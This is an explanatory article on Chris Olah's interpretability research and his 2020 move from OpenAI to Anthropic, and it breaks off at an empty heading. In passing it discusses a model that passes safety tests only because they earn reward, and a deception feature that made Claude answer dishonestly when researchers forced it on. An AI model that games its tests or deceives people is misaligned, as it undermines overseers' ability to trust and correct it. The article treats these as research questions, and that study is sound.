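# Chris Olah's move from OpenAI to Anthropic

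## Olah's work at OpenAI and the departures of December 2020

Christopher Olah is a Canadian machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. From 2018 until December 2020 he led the interpretability team at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT language models. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, with Dario and Daniela Amodei and other people who had recently left OpenAI. Documents from those months establish the dates and most of the names but contain very little about Olah's reasons for the move.

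Olah came to OpenAI from Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, where he had started as an intern in 2015. In 2017 he co-founded *Distill*, an online journal that put unusual weight on clear explanation and interactive diagrams. On his website, he describes his work as reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can understand. He named this approach mechanistic interpretability.

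### What the Clarity team did

Olah's team at OpenAI was a small one called Clarity. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, his slides for a computer vision conference in 2020, lists four colleagues on the team: Ludwig Schubert, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, then the usual kind for images.) The team tried the slower approach of working through one network neuron by neuron, while most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

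A neuron is one unit of a network. It takes the numbers that arrive from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Leaving out a constant term, that is

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the incoming numbers and the w's are the weights. Training sets the weights, so no engineer decides what a given neuron is for. Olah's plan had two steps, "not at all easy" ones by his own description: work out what every neuron responds to, then make sense of the weights that connect them. The order matters, because a weight is only a number until one knows what sits at each end of it.

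*Zoom In*, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published in *Distill* in March 2020, set out the programme. They took their examples from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog. Their basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Formally, a feature is a function that turns the input into a single number. It corresponds to a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of that layer's neurons, and often to just one neuron.

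Curve detectors are the example they worked out most fully. These are neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds to curves at one orientation, and together the family covers all orientations. Many researchers doubted that neurons had such meanings, so Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for the curve detectors. When they had a computer adjust an image to make a neuron fire strongly, the image filled with curves. When they rotated photographs that activated one neuron, its response gradually faded and its neighbour in the family began to fire. Perhaps the most persuasive argument was that when they set the weights by hand, using only their own understanding of how the detection worked, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that none of this ruled out some rare second stimulus that also activated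 the neurons.

A circuit is a group of connected features, with the weights between them, that carries out a recognisable computation. The full curve detectors, for instance, draw on cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between an earlier detector and a later one form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position in the image, and the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. Earlier detectors excite the later neuron if their orientation is similar and inhibit it if their orientation is opposite. Another circuit, for dog heads, runs across four layers and has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other and feed into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. In his slides, Olah reported a direct test of this kind of account, in which deleting a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify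 animals that faced right.

Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. One of them, which the team labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The images that excited it most contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things, so Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that it responds to some subtle visual property cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons are a serious problem for the second step of the plan. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them one at a time.

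In one layer, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs, rather than keeping a car neuron as one would expect. The mixing cannot come from a failure to tell cars and dogs apart, since the network had already done that. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network was using fewer neurons by letting features share them, which they called superposition.

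By 2020, Olah estimated that he and the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. InceptionV1 was an image network from 2014, while OpenAI's most prominent model by the middle of 2020 was GPT-3, a far larger network that works on text. Olah listed scaling to very large models among his open questions and suggested two possible approaches. Researchers could look for some higher-level organisation that would let them understand circuits in groups, or they could study only the differences between one network and the next. Goh had unpublished work on the second approach. Olah also wrote that no human yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

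*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a substantial piece of Clarity work, was published on 4 March 2021, after Olah had left OpenAI. The team examined CLIP, an OpenAI system that matches images with text, and found neurons that respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. OpenAI described a "Spider-Man" neuron that fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic book character. A finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By making that neuron fire, the team got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Photographs of handwritten words could also cause it to misclassify images. Some neurons made offensive associations, including one that linked the Middle East with terrorism and another that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

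CLIP could often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the team could not find a San Francisco neuron. OpenAI guessed that the information lay in some combination of neurons. The car circuit had presented the same difficulty a year earlier in a simpler network.

Goh led the CLIP research. According to the paper's list of contributions, Olah helped with the framing, mentored each member of the team, wrote the sections on neurons for geographical regions, and developed a visualisation technique that Goh then extended.

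### The departures

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) publicly announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Staff had heard the news at a meeting earlier in the month. Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project, which they had told the company would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wished Amodei "and his co-founders" well, so OpenAI evidently knew that the group meant to found something. OpenAI did not name Olah, or anyone else in the group apart from Amodei, in the statement.

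The rest of the statement concerned a reorganisation meant to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Mira Murati, who had helped lead the launch of the company's first commercial product that year, became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. Altman called safer AI a company-wide priority and a key part of her new role. Murati promised that OpenAI would keep publishing research "independent of our immediate product goals". The CLIP paper of the following March is at least consistent with that promise.

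OpenAI's statement is good evidence for Amodei's title, the date, and the fact that others were leaving too, because the company had little reason to get these wrong. It is also good evidence that OpenAI wanted outsiders to see the split as a friendly parting between people with a common goal. All the quotations fit that picture, including the one OpenAI selected from Amodei's farewell to the staff. But a company with a new product to sell would be unlikely to use its year-end message to air a quarrel over safety, money or control, or to say exactly how many people it was losing. The lack of any quarrel in the statement is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

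The remark about research and products may not explain why Olah left. OpenAI was relaying what the group had told it, qualified with "probably", and the group's plans for a new project may well be connected to its reasons for leaving but are not the same thing. The remark also describes the group as a whole, and Olah may have cared about the balance between research and products more or less than Amodei did. His published work was on the inner workings of networks and had no obvious tie to OpenAI's products.

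The statement is consistent with the reorganisation having either caused the departures or resulted from them. The departing group expected to do less product work just as OpenAI drew research and product closer together, which does look like a difference in direction. But the departures could easily have prompted the reorganisation, since a company that loses its vice president of research has to rearrange its management.

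Olah announced his departure on Twitter, as did Jack Clark, who worked on AI policy, according to a comment by Neel Nanda on the AI forum LessWrong, under Kokotajlo's (2020) post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. The comment gives no motive. Clark (2021) wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 230*, on 4 January 2021 that he had left "to work on something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he had much to say about it.

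By the end of that month, the "handful" had grown to eight names in *January 2021 News*, a newsletter by Gwern (2021), a pseudonymous writer on AI: Dario Amodei, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown, Tom Henighan, Olah, Clark, Ben Mann and Paul Christiano. Gwern wrote that most of them were going to "an unspecified new entity". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion added three more from their LinkedIn profiles: Daniela Amodei, who apparently left in December, Nicholas Joseph in January and Amanda Askell in February. The departures stretched over about three months, and not everyone went to the same place. Jacob Jackson, who left in the same period, had a separate project.

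Outside observers soon described this as an exodus of safety staff. MIRI (2021), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, reported in its March newsletter that "OpenAI safety researchers" including Amodei, Christiano and Olah had departed. The description is reasonable for those three but fits the whole group less well, because Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3 and Clark worked on policy.

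Another commenter on LessWrong asked whether the team Olah led was moving with him. Most of it stayed, at least at first, so OpenAI kept much of the expertise he had helped to build. In the author list of the CLIP paper, Goh and colleagues gave OpenAI as the affiliation of Goh, Cammarata and Petrov, but gave no affiliation for Olah and Schubert. On the day the paper came out, Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) identified Goh as OpenAI's lead researcher on Clarity. So three of the four colleagues Olah had listed in 2020 were still at OpenAI in March 2021, and the Clarity name was still in use there after he left.

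Olah left OpenAI in late 2020. Anthropic was founded in January 2021, and the public heard little about it until the spring. On 28 May 2021, the same day that the Financial Times linked the split to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million. In *Anthropic AI*, a page of notes on the company's origins, Matuschak quotes the goal it gave at the time: research that would allow it to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them for people's benefit. The plan put research first, much as OpenAI had predicted in December, but it also included building and deploying stronger systems, so Olah's move did not take him away from the development of powerful AI.

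## What Olah has said about interpretability, large models and Anthropic

Olah defended that choice a few months later in his first podcast interview, with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The nonprofit released the conversation as two episodes in August 2021. *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* covers his research and his argument for Anthropic, while the other episode is mostly about his life. Anthropic had 17 people at the time, and Olah spent part of the interview recruiting engineers and a security specialist, so he was making a case for joining the company rather than explaining why he had left OpenAI.

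### The argument for training large models

Olah told Wiblin that he had no very confident view of what the safety problem looks like. He had often been wrong about it, and he thought theorising in advance could easily lead people astray, so he wanted to examine real systems. Tests alone would not show whether a system was safe, because they cover only the situations somebody thought of. A model could also pass them for the wrong reason, for instance if its internal algorithm was geared to obtaining reward and helping people happened to earn it.

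He also argued that large models, meaning those near the largest size anyone can train at the time, differ in kind from small ones. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which relate a model's size to its loss, a measure of how badly it performs. The best known has roughly the form

loss = a × N^(−k)

where N is the number of parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets) and a and k are positive constants. Each doubling of N therefore cuts the loss by the same fraction. Particular abilities do not follow such a smooth path. Olah's example was arithmetic, which a smaller model cannot do and a larger one suddenly can. He suspected that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps at different sizes, and he said outright that the prospect of surprises was a reason to look carefully inside large models.

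Dishonesty was another example. Some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they answered correctly when someone phrased them differently. Nobody could study this in small models, which struggled to produce coherent text.

Olah thought that large models were "basically inevitable", so safety researchers could either work on models that other people had trained and accept being one to three years behind, or train large models themselves and do the safety research alongside. He estimated that safety researchers would be six months to a year behind at a company that trains large models but does not tie its safety work closely to the scaling, and much further behind at academic labs. Running large models takes special software, and the people who trained them may be the only ones who know how to work with them. Some people worry that the most valuable safety research will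 be possible only at the end, on the most powerful systems. Olah said they should see a couple of years less delay as extra time to work on those systems.

Olah states all of these steps himself, but the argument depends on at least two more that he leaves unstated: that a start-up could raise enough money to keep up with the largest models, and that safety work would not be neglected in favor of scaling once the same team did both. Neither was obvious for a company of 17 people already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on computing.

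Wiblin asked whether another lab training large models would bring dangerous ones closer. Olah had "a lot of sympathy" for the worry. He feared races in which companies cut corners on safety, and he accepted that each visible increase in computing power encourages others to follow. But he expected Anthropic to have only a marginal effect, since many organisations were already building large models. He also thought a lot would depend on how a lab behaved, such as whether it trained models slightly smaller than the biggest existing ones or larger, and whether it publicised results with flashy demonstrations or dry technical reports.

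He had two supporting arguments. The first was that if deep learning is too dangerous however carefully people go about it, the world probably needs something drastic, such as a moratorium on models above a certain size. He did not expect that without compelling evidence, which he thought could come only from work on large models. The second was that if AI can be made safe, it could do a great deal about global poverty, factory farming and disease, and he thought that missing the opportunity could be an equally great failure. The moratorium argument is convenient for a company that wants to build large models, because it gives a reason to build them even if they are a mistake. It also relies on the company publicising evidence against its own products.

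### Why a new company?

OpenAI had already trained GPT-3, so the need for large models was at least as good a reason for Olah to stay there. It could still have been a reason to leave if OpenAI had kept its safety researchers apart from its scaling work, leaving them six months to a year behind, but Olah did not say this about OpenAI. He told 80,000 Hours that the Clarity team's CLIP research would have been impossible without state-of-the-art models and close integration with the effort to build them, which suggests that the team was not kept apart.

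Olah's rough numbers don't explain his move from OpenAI to Anthropic either. He imagined a lab that spent 5% of its effort on safety, against 50% or 70% at Anthropic, and supposed that access to large models might make safety research 20 times as effective. Using the 50% figure, Anthropic would do 10 × 20 = 200 times as much effective safety work, for the same total effort, as a 5% lab without large models. But OpenAI also had large models, so the factor of 20 cancels out. Olah called the effectiveness of work on large models the biggest consideration for him, but it does the least to distinguish the two companies. The remaining factor of ten comes from percentages he made up for illustration.

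Another remark in the interview seems to further weaken the case for a new lab. When asked what researchers with small budgets could do, Olah recommended interpretability, because many people can study a model that one organisation has trained. OpenAI was already hosting Microscope, a website where anyone could look up individual neurons in standard image networks. On this view, an interpretability researcher needs access to a large model but doesn't need to work at the company that trains it. Olah would presumably reply that access is not enough, because very large models require special engineering. That is a good reason to work at a company that trains them, but OpenAI was already such a company.

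Olah came closest to explaining why he left OpenAI when he listed what was unusual about Anthropic. He said it focused on safety, made a "big bet" on interpretability, and put scaling, interpretability, human feedback and the effects on society into one closely knit team with a single research agenda. He also thought it healthy for everyone in an organisation, including engineers, to care about its mission. A reader could take each point as a criticism of OpenAI, but Olah did not present them that way. Wiblin had asked about Anthropic's plans, not the departure, so the lack of criticism may mean little. A founder trying to hire people also has good reason to avoid criticising his last employer.

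In the companion episode, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah explained his earlier move from Google to OpenAI. At Google he had an "idiosyncratic" idea of how to do interpretability research, and he wanted to build a group around it and share the work publicly as it went along. He, his manager and Jeff Dean, a senior figure at Google, agreed that Google was probably not the best place for this. He went to OpenAI and founded the Clarity team, which he called a "really positive and really incredible experience". Olah also said he had been friends with Dario Amodei since about 2012, when Amodei was a graduate student. The friendship may help explain why he joined Amodei's project, though he did not give it as a reason.

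Olah's argument explains why he wanted to work somewhere that trained large models and did safety research on them, but readers can infer little from it about what, if anything, was wrong with OpenAI. Perhaps the most personal thing he said about the new job was that he wanted to "dive into understanding what's going on inside these large models".

### What success would look like

Wiblin asked how interpretability could prevent an AI system from failing. Olah answered with a series of outcomes, from the most ambitious to the most modest:

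1. Researchers completely understand a transformative AI system, meaning one powerful enough to change the world dramatically, and can be confident that nothing unsafe is going on inside it. Ideally they also learn from it. Olah was attracted to the idea of a "microscope AI", which people would use to understand the world better instead of having it act for them.
2. They cannot understand the whole system but do understand one slice of it, such as its social reasoning, well enough to tell whether it is being manipulative.
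3. They catch some problems, with no guarantee of catching all the problems of any kind. Each one they catch gives them a chance to start again before the system does harm.
4. They cannot be confident of catching problems in the final system, but what they find in earlier ones shows society how common such problems are as systems become more powerful.

Wiblin objected that finding 80% of the problems would be little comfort to anyone who expects AI to become superintelligent very quickly, because a single missed error could then be catastrophic. Olah said he still hoped to catch them all. He added that most people with that expectation should value the fourth outcome too, because governments and companies are much more likely to coordinate over concrete examples of unsafe systems than over an abstract danger. This seems only partly right to me, because examples help if they arrive early enough,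 but a very fast transition leaves little time to act on them.

Because the list includes weaker outcomes, the research plan would keep much of its value even if full understanding turned out to be impossible. But they give less protection, and a company that relied on the third outcome would be deploying systems that still had faults nobody had found.

### A gap of 3.5 million

The most ambitious outcome depends on scaling up the analysis, which Olah named as the problem that scared him most. The largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, he estimated, and GPT-3 had 175 billion:

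175,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 3,500,000

This compares a fragment of one network with the whole of another. Olah used "carefully understood" to mean something like being able to write the weights by hand, as the team had done for curve detectors. That is much harder than knowing what a neuron responds to.

He was still optimistic, partly because of symmetry. Many features, like the curve detectors, are transformed copies of one another that connect to earlier features in the same way, so someone who understands one copy understands the rest. Olah said this had simplified the curve circuits about 50-fold. If the same reduction applied across a whole language model, the gap would fall from 3.5 million to 70,000. He also thought that society might pay for 1,000 people to audit important systems. Wiblin supposed that about ten people were doing such work, so this would be a 100-fold increase and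 would bring the gap down to 700. These estimates are generous, because the rotation that relates curve detectors has no obvious counterpart in text, and output rarely grows in proportion to the number of people working.

Olah also hoped that larger models would be easier to interpret, because weak models mix concepts together and stronger ones seem to separate them. The most rigorous evidence he could offer was Jacob Hilton's research, in which features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse, though data diversity is not the same as model size. Polysemantic neurons could cancel the benefit. A larger model has more neurons but also more things worth representing, and Olah said nobody knew which effect would be stronger.

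Olah seemed to find the search for larger structures, which he had suggested in 2020, more promising. He compared it to medicine, where a doctor treating a heart patient can ignore the foot. If researchers could find the part of a model involved in social reasoning, they could examine it closely and skip most of the rest. This would be enough for the second outcome on his list. It is perhaps the only one of his proposals that could reduce the work by several orders of magnitude at once, but it was also the least developed. He called having AI systems do the analysis a "good fallback", but he wanted humans to understand the models and thought the existing proposals were immature.

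He put his overall confidence above 50% and joked that he was "probably slightly delusionally optimistic". He had only recently started working on language models, called himself an amateur in that area, and had so far worked out a couple of simple circuits.

### What he has said since

Three years later, Olah was more confident about the method in a long conversation included in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024). He recalled thinking for a while that the research might end with an explanation of why understanding networks was intractable. Then his team had success with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate mixed features, first on a tiny model and later on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. He said this removed a significant part of the risk, though the research "might still very well fail".

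The results relate to the outcomes he listed in 2021. The team found a feature related to deception, and when they forced it to be active, Claude began to answer dishonestly. This is some progress towards understanding a slice of a model. Detecting deception that nobody has induced is harder, and Olah said the work on lying was in its early days. He suspected that the team could see only a small fraction of the features in a model, and compared the rest to dark matter. He also said there was still a "ladder to climb" from features and circuits to the large-scale behaviour that people care about, so the larger structures he had hoped for in 2021 were still missing. He mentioned his time at OpenAI only in passing and gave no reason for leaving.

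On 25 May 2026, Olah spoke at the Vatican, where Pope Leo XIV was presenting an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) about AI. Anthropic published the speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026). Olah said that every frontier lab, "including Anthropic", works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". He listed the pressure to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitical pressure, pride and ambition. He said good intentions would not remove the influence of these incentives, so he asked for critics outside the labs who would say when the labs were failing.

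In 2021 Olah had been more hopeful about commercial incentives. He told 80,000 Hours that unreliability was becoming the main limit on the economic value of AI, so a company that was good at making models safe might also earn more. Anthropic's first investors were individuals, led by Jaan Tallinn, who cares a lot about AI safety, and its legal form allowed it to put its mission above shareholder value. Olah had also said of the danger of races that "we can be pretty responsible about that". His earlier and later positions are compatible, since safety can increase earnings in some cases and cost money in others, but by 2026 he no longer treated Anthropic's sincerity as a sufficient safeguard.

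Fortune (2026) interpreted the speech as describing a paradox between building a frontier company and keeping to a mission. The speech was hardly a break with Anthropic, which presented the appearance as part of its own effort to widen the conversation about AI. In an opinion piece, Wagman (2026) set the remarks beside Dario Amodei's statement that AI companies are themselves "the next tier of risk". The speech also does not help explain the events of 2020, because Olah criticized every frontier lab without singling out OpenAI.

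A safety-focused lab may still do better research because it has the models, which was the core of the argument in 2021, but Olah does not think its purpose exempts it from the pressures on its rivals. As a remedy, he asked at the Vatican for "informed critics" outside the leading companies. He had earlier told Wiblin that researchers outside those companies lag years behind and lack the equipment and expertise to study the newest models, and he did not say how the critics would get the information.

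## What colleagues, reporters and critics say about the split

Anthropic's other founders have said far more than Olah about why the group left OpenAI, and reporters have added details from unnamed insiders. The reasons they give are OpenAI's commercial direction, its attitude to safety, distrust of its leaders, and a wish to run a research programme without interference. Almost all of this evidence concerns Dario and Daniela Amodei, or the founders as a group.

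### Commercial direction

In May 2021, the Financial Times gave an early explanation in a sentence that Matuschak quotes. It cited two people familiar with the split, who said it followed "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. "Direction" could cover research or safety as well as sales, so the sentence doesn't show that the founders objected to OpenAI becoming a business. The word "followed" also doesn't quite establish that the differences caused the split.

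On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Dario Amodei denied that the group left because it disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialisation. He and his colleagues had built GPT-3, which OpenAI went on to sell, and he had helped to commercialise it. But he also recalled a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. He and the newspaper's sources may therefore disagree less than it seems, since people can welcome an investment and still argue about its terms.

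One of those terms comes up in *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unsigned summary of reporting by The New Yorker. OpenAI's charter, which Dario helped to draft, obliged the company to give up resources to any competitor closer to building safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of work). According to the summary, Dario found a provision in the Microsoft deal that let Microsoft block mergers, which would have made the promise nearly worthless. Altman reportedly denied that the provision existed until Dario read it aloud. An unsigned summary is weak evidence for this exchange, but the chapter *Gods and Demons* in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) supports part of it, saying that Altman's lack of transparency about the deal alarmed Dario. On this version, Dario cared about the deal mainly because of safety and honesty.

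A 2026 account by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, also carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, gives better evidence of a disagreement about business. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Dario wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. He counted OpenAI among the market companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products. Public-good companies do safety research and work on the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, so he still wanted a company that sold products. He had probably already decided to leave when he wrote the memo, and it may be more a manifesto than a record of why he left.

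None of these accounts links the Microsoft deal or OpenAI's products to Olah.

### Safety

Hao says that Dario and his fellow founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman and other OpenAI executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. This implicitly includes Olah, but Hao goes on to describe only Dario's views.

Altman has partly accepted this kind of explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling The New Yorker that his "vibes" don't fit with much of "this traditional A.I.-safety stuff". But he was explaining why so many safety researchers had left OpenAI, so his remark reveals little about any one person's decision in 2020.

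Dario describes disagreements over safety as only part of the reason for leaving. In Bloomberg's June 2026 film *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, he said the group did disagree with OpenAI over safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave". He had told Fridman that safety was always part of OpenAI's messaging, and that he wanted it to be more than something a company says to recruit people. He seems to have thought that OpenAI's leaders did not mean what they said about safety, so his disagreement with them over safety is hard to separate from his distrust of them.

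Olah was interested in safety before he joined OpenAI. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the founders that Anthropic recorded, Dario recalled that he and Olah wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* while they were both at Google because people usually discussed safety in very abstract terms, and they wanted to connect it to the machine learning of the time. Olah therefore plausibly cared about OpenAI's safety practices, but this is not evidence that he found them inadequate.

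### Trust in OpenAI's leaders

Drawing on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, Hagey describes years of quarrels among OpenAI's senior staff. In 2017 Elon Musk, then the main funder, asked for a list of what each employee had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, which Dario thought needlessly cruel. Early the next year Dario agreed to stay on the condition that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the co-founders, would not be in charge, and Altman promised this. Dario later learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire him if he did a bad job, and felt that this conflicted with the promise.

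The next quarrel began when Brockman wanted to join the project that produced the GPT models and Dario wanted to keep him out. Daniela offered to step down as co-lead rather than have Brockman join. Dario also felt that Altman underplayed his contributions, and he was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. These grievances were more about power and credit than the dangers of AI.

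Some months after Dario's promotion to vice president in late 2019, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it. In Hagey's account, Altman said he had heard this from another executive. Daniela called the executive into the room, and she said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it. He has since said this is not quite how he remembers it and that he accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior". When he later went to Dario's house to ask him to stay, Dario said that to stay, he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

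According to Hao's book, as cited by Fortune (2025), the Amodeis described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Dario's public account has become blunter over time. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022, he spoke of wanting an organisation devoted to one research bet. In 2024 he said to Fridman that one "might" think another company's leaders are dishonest, and added, "Who knows?" In 2026 he told Bloomberg that it is very hard to keep working with a company when you feel its leaders are not honest.

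He may have held back at first, or the rivalry may have affected his memory. Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI and Anthropic were both moving towards selling shares to the public, so each had a financial interest in its reputation. Hagey's sources date the distrust to as early as 2018, but they were also speaking years later, and some of them worked for one of the two companies.

During Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer confronted Altman with past accusations by Dario and others, Parameter reports, and Altman insisted that he was trustworthy. He also rejected other witnesses' testimony that he was dishonest. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition in the same lawsuit in October 2025. He confirmed that he had written to board members that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", but he also said that Altman should have rejected Dario's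 conditions outright. According to Sutskever's memo, Dario had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever admitted that he did not know the conditions precisely, and he was hardly neutral, since Dario had tried to keep him from running the company.

Olah does not appear in any of these scenes, but he was a longtime friend of Dario. In the founders' conversation, Olah said he first met Dario and Jared Kaplan, another founder, when he was 19, and later had a desk next to Dario's at Google Brain. Daniela mentioned working with him at OpenAI. He may well have taken the Amodeis' side or trusted their judgement, but nobody reports that he had a quarrel of his own with Altman.

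### A research programme of their own

The founders' first detailed explanation was the mildest. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela said that seven people had moved together from OpenAI to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed about AI and safety. Dario described the bet as scaling plus safety. He said they had been making this bet inside a larger organisation and concluded that it would be better to have an organisation that made every strategic decision with the bet in mind. Daniela gave a similar answer to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026): "We were running towards something versus running away from something."

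Nobody seems to dispute that the founders wanted to run research their own way, and this fits what OpenAI said in December 2020. It is less clear whether that was enough to make them leave, because Dario already had a great deal of influence over OpenAI's research. This motive is also hard to separate from the struggle over power, since people with that aim will usually want the authority to pursue it.

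This explanation is the most likely to apply to Olah. He told 80,000 Hours that he valued Anthropic's big bet on interpretability and its single research agenda, and Daniela named some of his earlier research when she described what the team was known for. Dario later said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Anthropic had Olah and one of its first teams work on interpretability for three or four years with "no commercial application whatsoever". A researcher would have good reason to want that arrangement. But OpenAI's Clarity team had also done interpretability research with no obvious product, so OpenAI had not forbidden such work.

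In the conversation that Anthropic recorded, one founder said they trusted Dario and Daniela but had not wanted to leave OpenAI, partly because they doubted that more AI labs would be good for the world. They had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where they could focus on safety, but said that over time it "maybe wasn't as good a fit". They argued for a long time that the new organisation should be a nonprofit devoted to safety research, and gave way only after facing the practical constraints.

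The transcript does not label its speakers. The remark mentions Dario and Daniela, so neither of them made it, but several of the others could have. Olah gave 80,000 Hours a different reason for joining OpenAI, which was that it suited his approach to interpretability better than Google did. He could have had both reasons, so he may still be the speaker. If he was, the remark would be the most direct statement of his feelings about the move, and it would suggest that he was not eager to go. Without knowing who spoke, we can conclude only that at least one founder went reluctantly.

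### The case against the founders

Critics in the AI safety community argue that the founders helped create the danger they later warned about. Dario and his colleagues launched GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. Dario told Fortune (2023) that the group believed, more than most people at OpenAI, that models would keep improving with more computing power. The critics say that nobody else was then ready to train language models at that scale, that rival laboratories learned from GPT-3 what was possible, and that the founders then started another competing company.

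The founders said in their recorded conversation that the scaling research at OpenAI began within the safety team Dario had started, because they thought forecasting AI's progress would help people take safety seriously. They also wanted models capable enough to learn from human feedback, a method that trains a model towards the answers people prefer when comparing them. Hao likewise writes that scaling laws and several other sources of OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects. Critics think these origins make matters worse, because the same research made the models easier to sell.

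The founders' main defence is the one Olah gave, that safety research needs large models. Expanding on Olah's example of arithmetic, Dario told the Future of Life Institute that a model with five billion parameters always fails at adding two- or three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion gets them right perhaps 70% or 80% of the time. He thought studying such jumps now could prepare researchers for abrupt changes in more powerful systems. He compared a large model to a computing cluster, as infrastructure that researchers can take in a safe or an unsafe direction.

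This is a good argument for studying large models, but it doesn't show that safety researchers should be among the first to build them. Building a cluster also doesn't prompt rivals to build a more dangerous one. The founders answer that objection with the idea of a "race to the top", in which a company that is both safe and commercially successful gives its competitors a reason to copy its practices. Dario gave Fridman the example of interpretability, Olah's field, where other companies set up their own teams after Anthropic invested in it. That is a benefit if Anthropic caused it, though a team that studies models is much easier to copy than a decision to delay a model.

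The critics' charge about GPT-3 and scaling laws applies less to Olah than their charge of joining the race. One founder said that all of them had "touched or worked on" GPT-3 and scaling laws, but Olah's published research at OpenAI was mostly about networks that process images, and he did not co-write the scaling laws paper. The charge of joining the race applies to him because he co-founded Anthropic and publicly defended training large models.

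### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic later set conditions on its own scaling. Its responsible scaling policy grew out of conversations in late 2022 between Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI around the same time as Anthropic's founders. They first considered capping the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then settled on a series of thresholds, each with tests for dangerous abilities and stricter safeguards. In a conversation Anthropic recorded, one founder called the policy "the holy document for Anthropic", and another said that if safety research fell behind, "we're gonna block".

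In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It would probably defend that decision with the founders' earlier argument that a company which declines to build powerful AI cannot show the rest of the industry how to build it safely. A company that pauses alone risks losing its influence in the same way. But outsiders could check whether Anthropic had kept a promise to pause much more easily than they can check whether it is making its rivals safer by competing with them.

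## How his research changed after the move

At Anthropic, Olah turned from image networks to language models, beginning with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which he wrote with Nelson Elhage and other colleagues. Transformers are the kind of network behind GPT-3 and Claude. The team compared its work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, in a passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

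Olah would probably have moved to language models at OpenAI too, since the company already had GPT-3 and the Clarity team had moved beyond pure image networks with CLIP. His research programme changed much less than the kind of model he studied. In a job advertisement that names Olah as research lead, Anthropic traces its interpretability team's work back to the original circuits articles and the CLIP paper. Polysemantic neurons, which had obstructed the programme at OpenAI, were still a problem and seemed to be more common in language models.

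### Superposition in a small model

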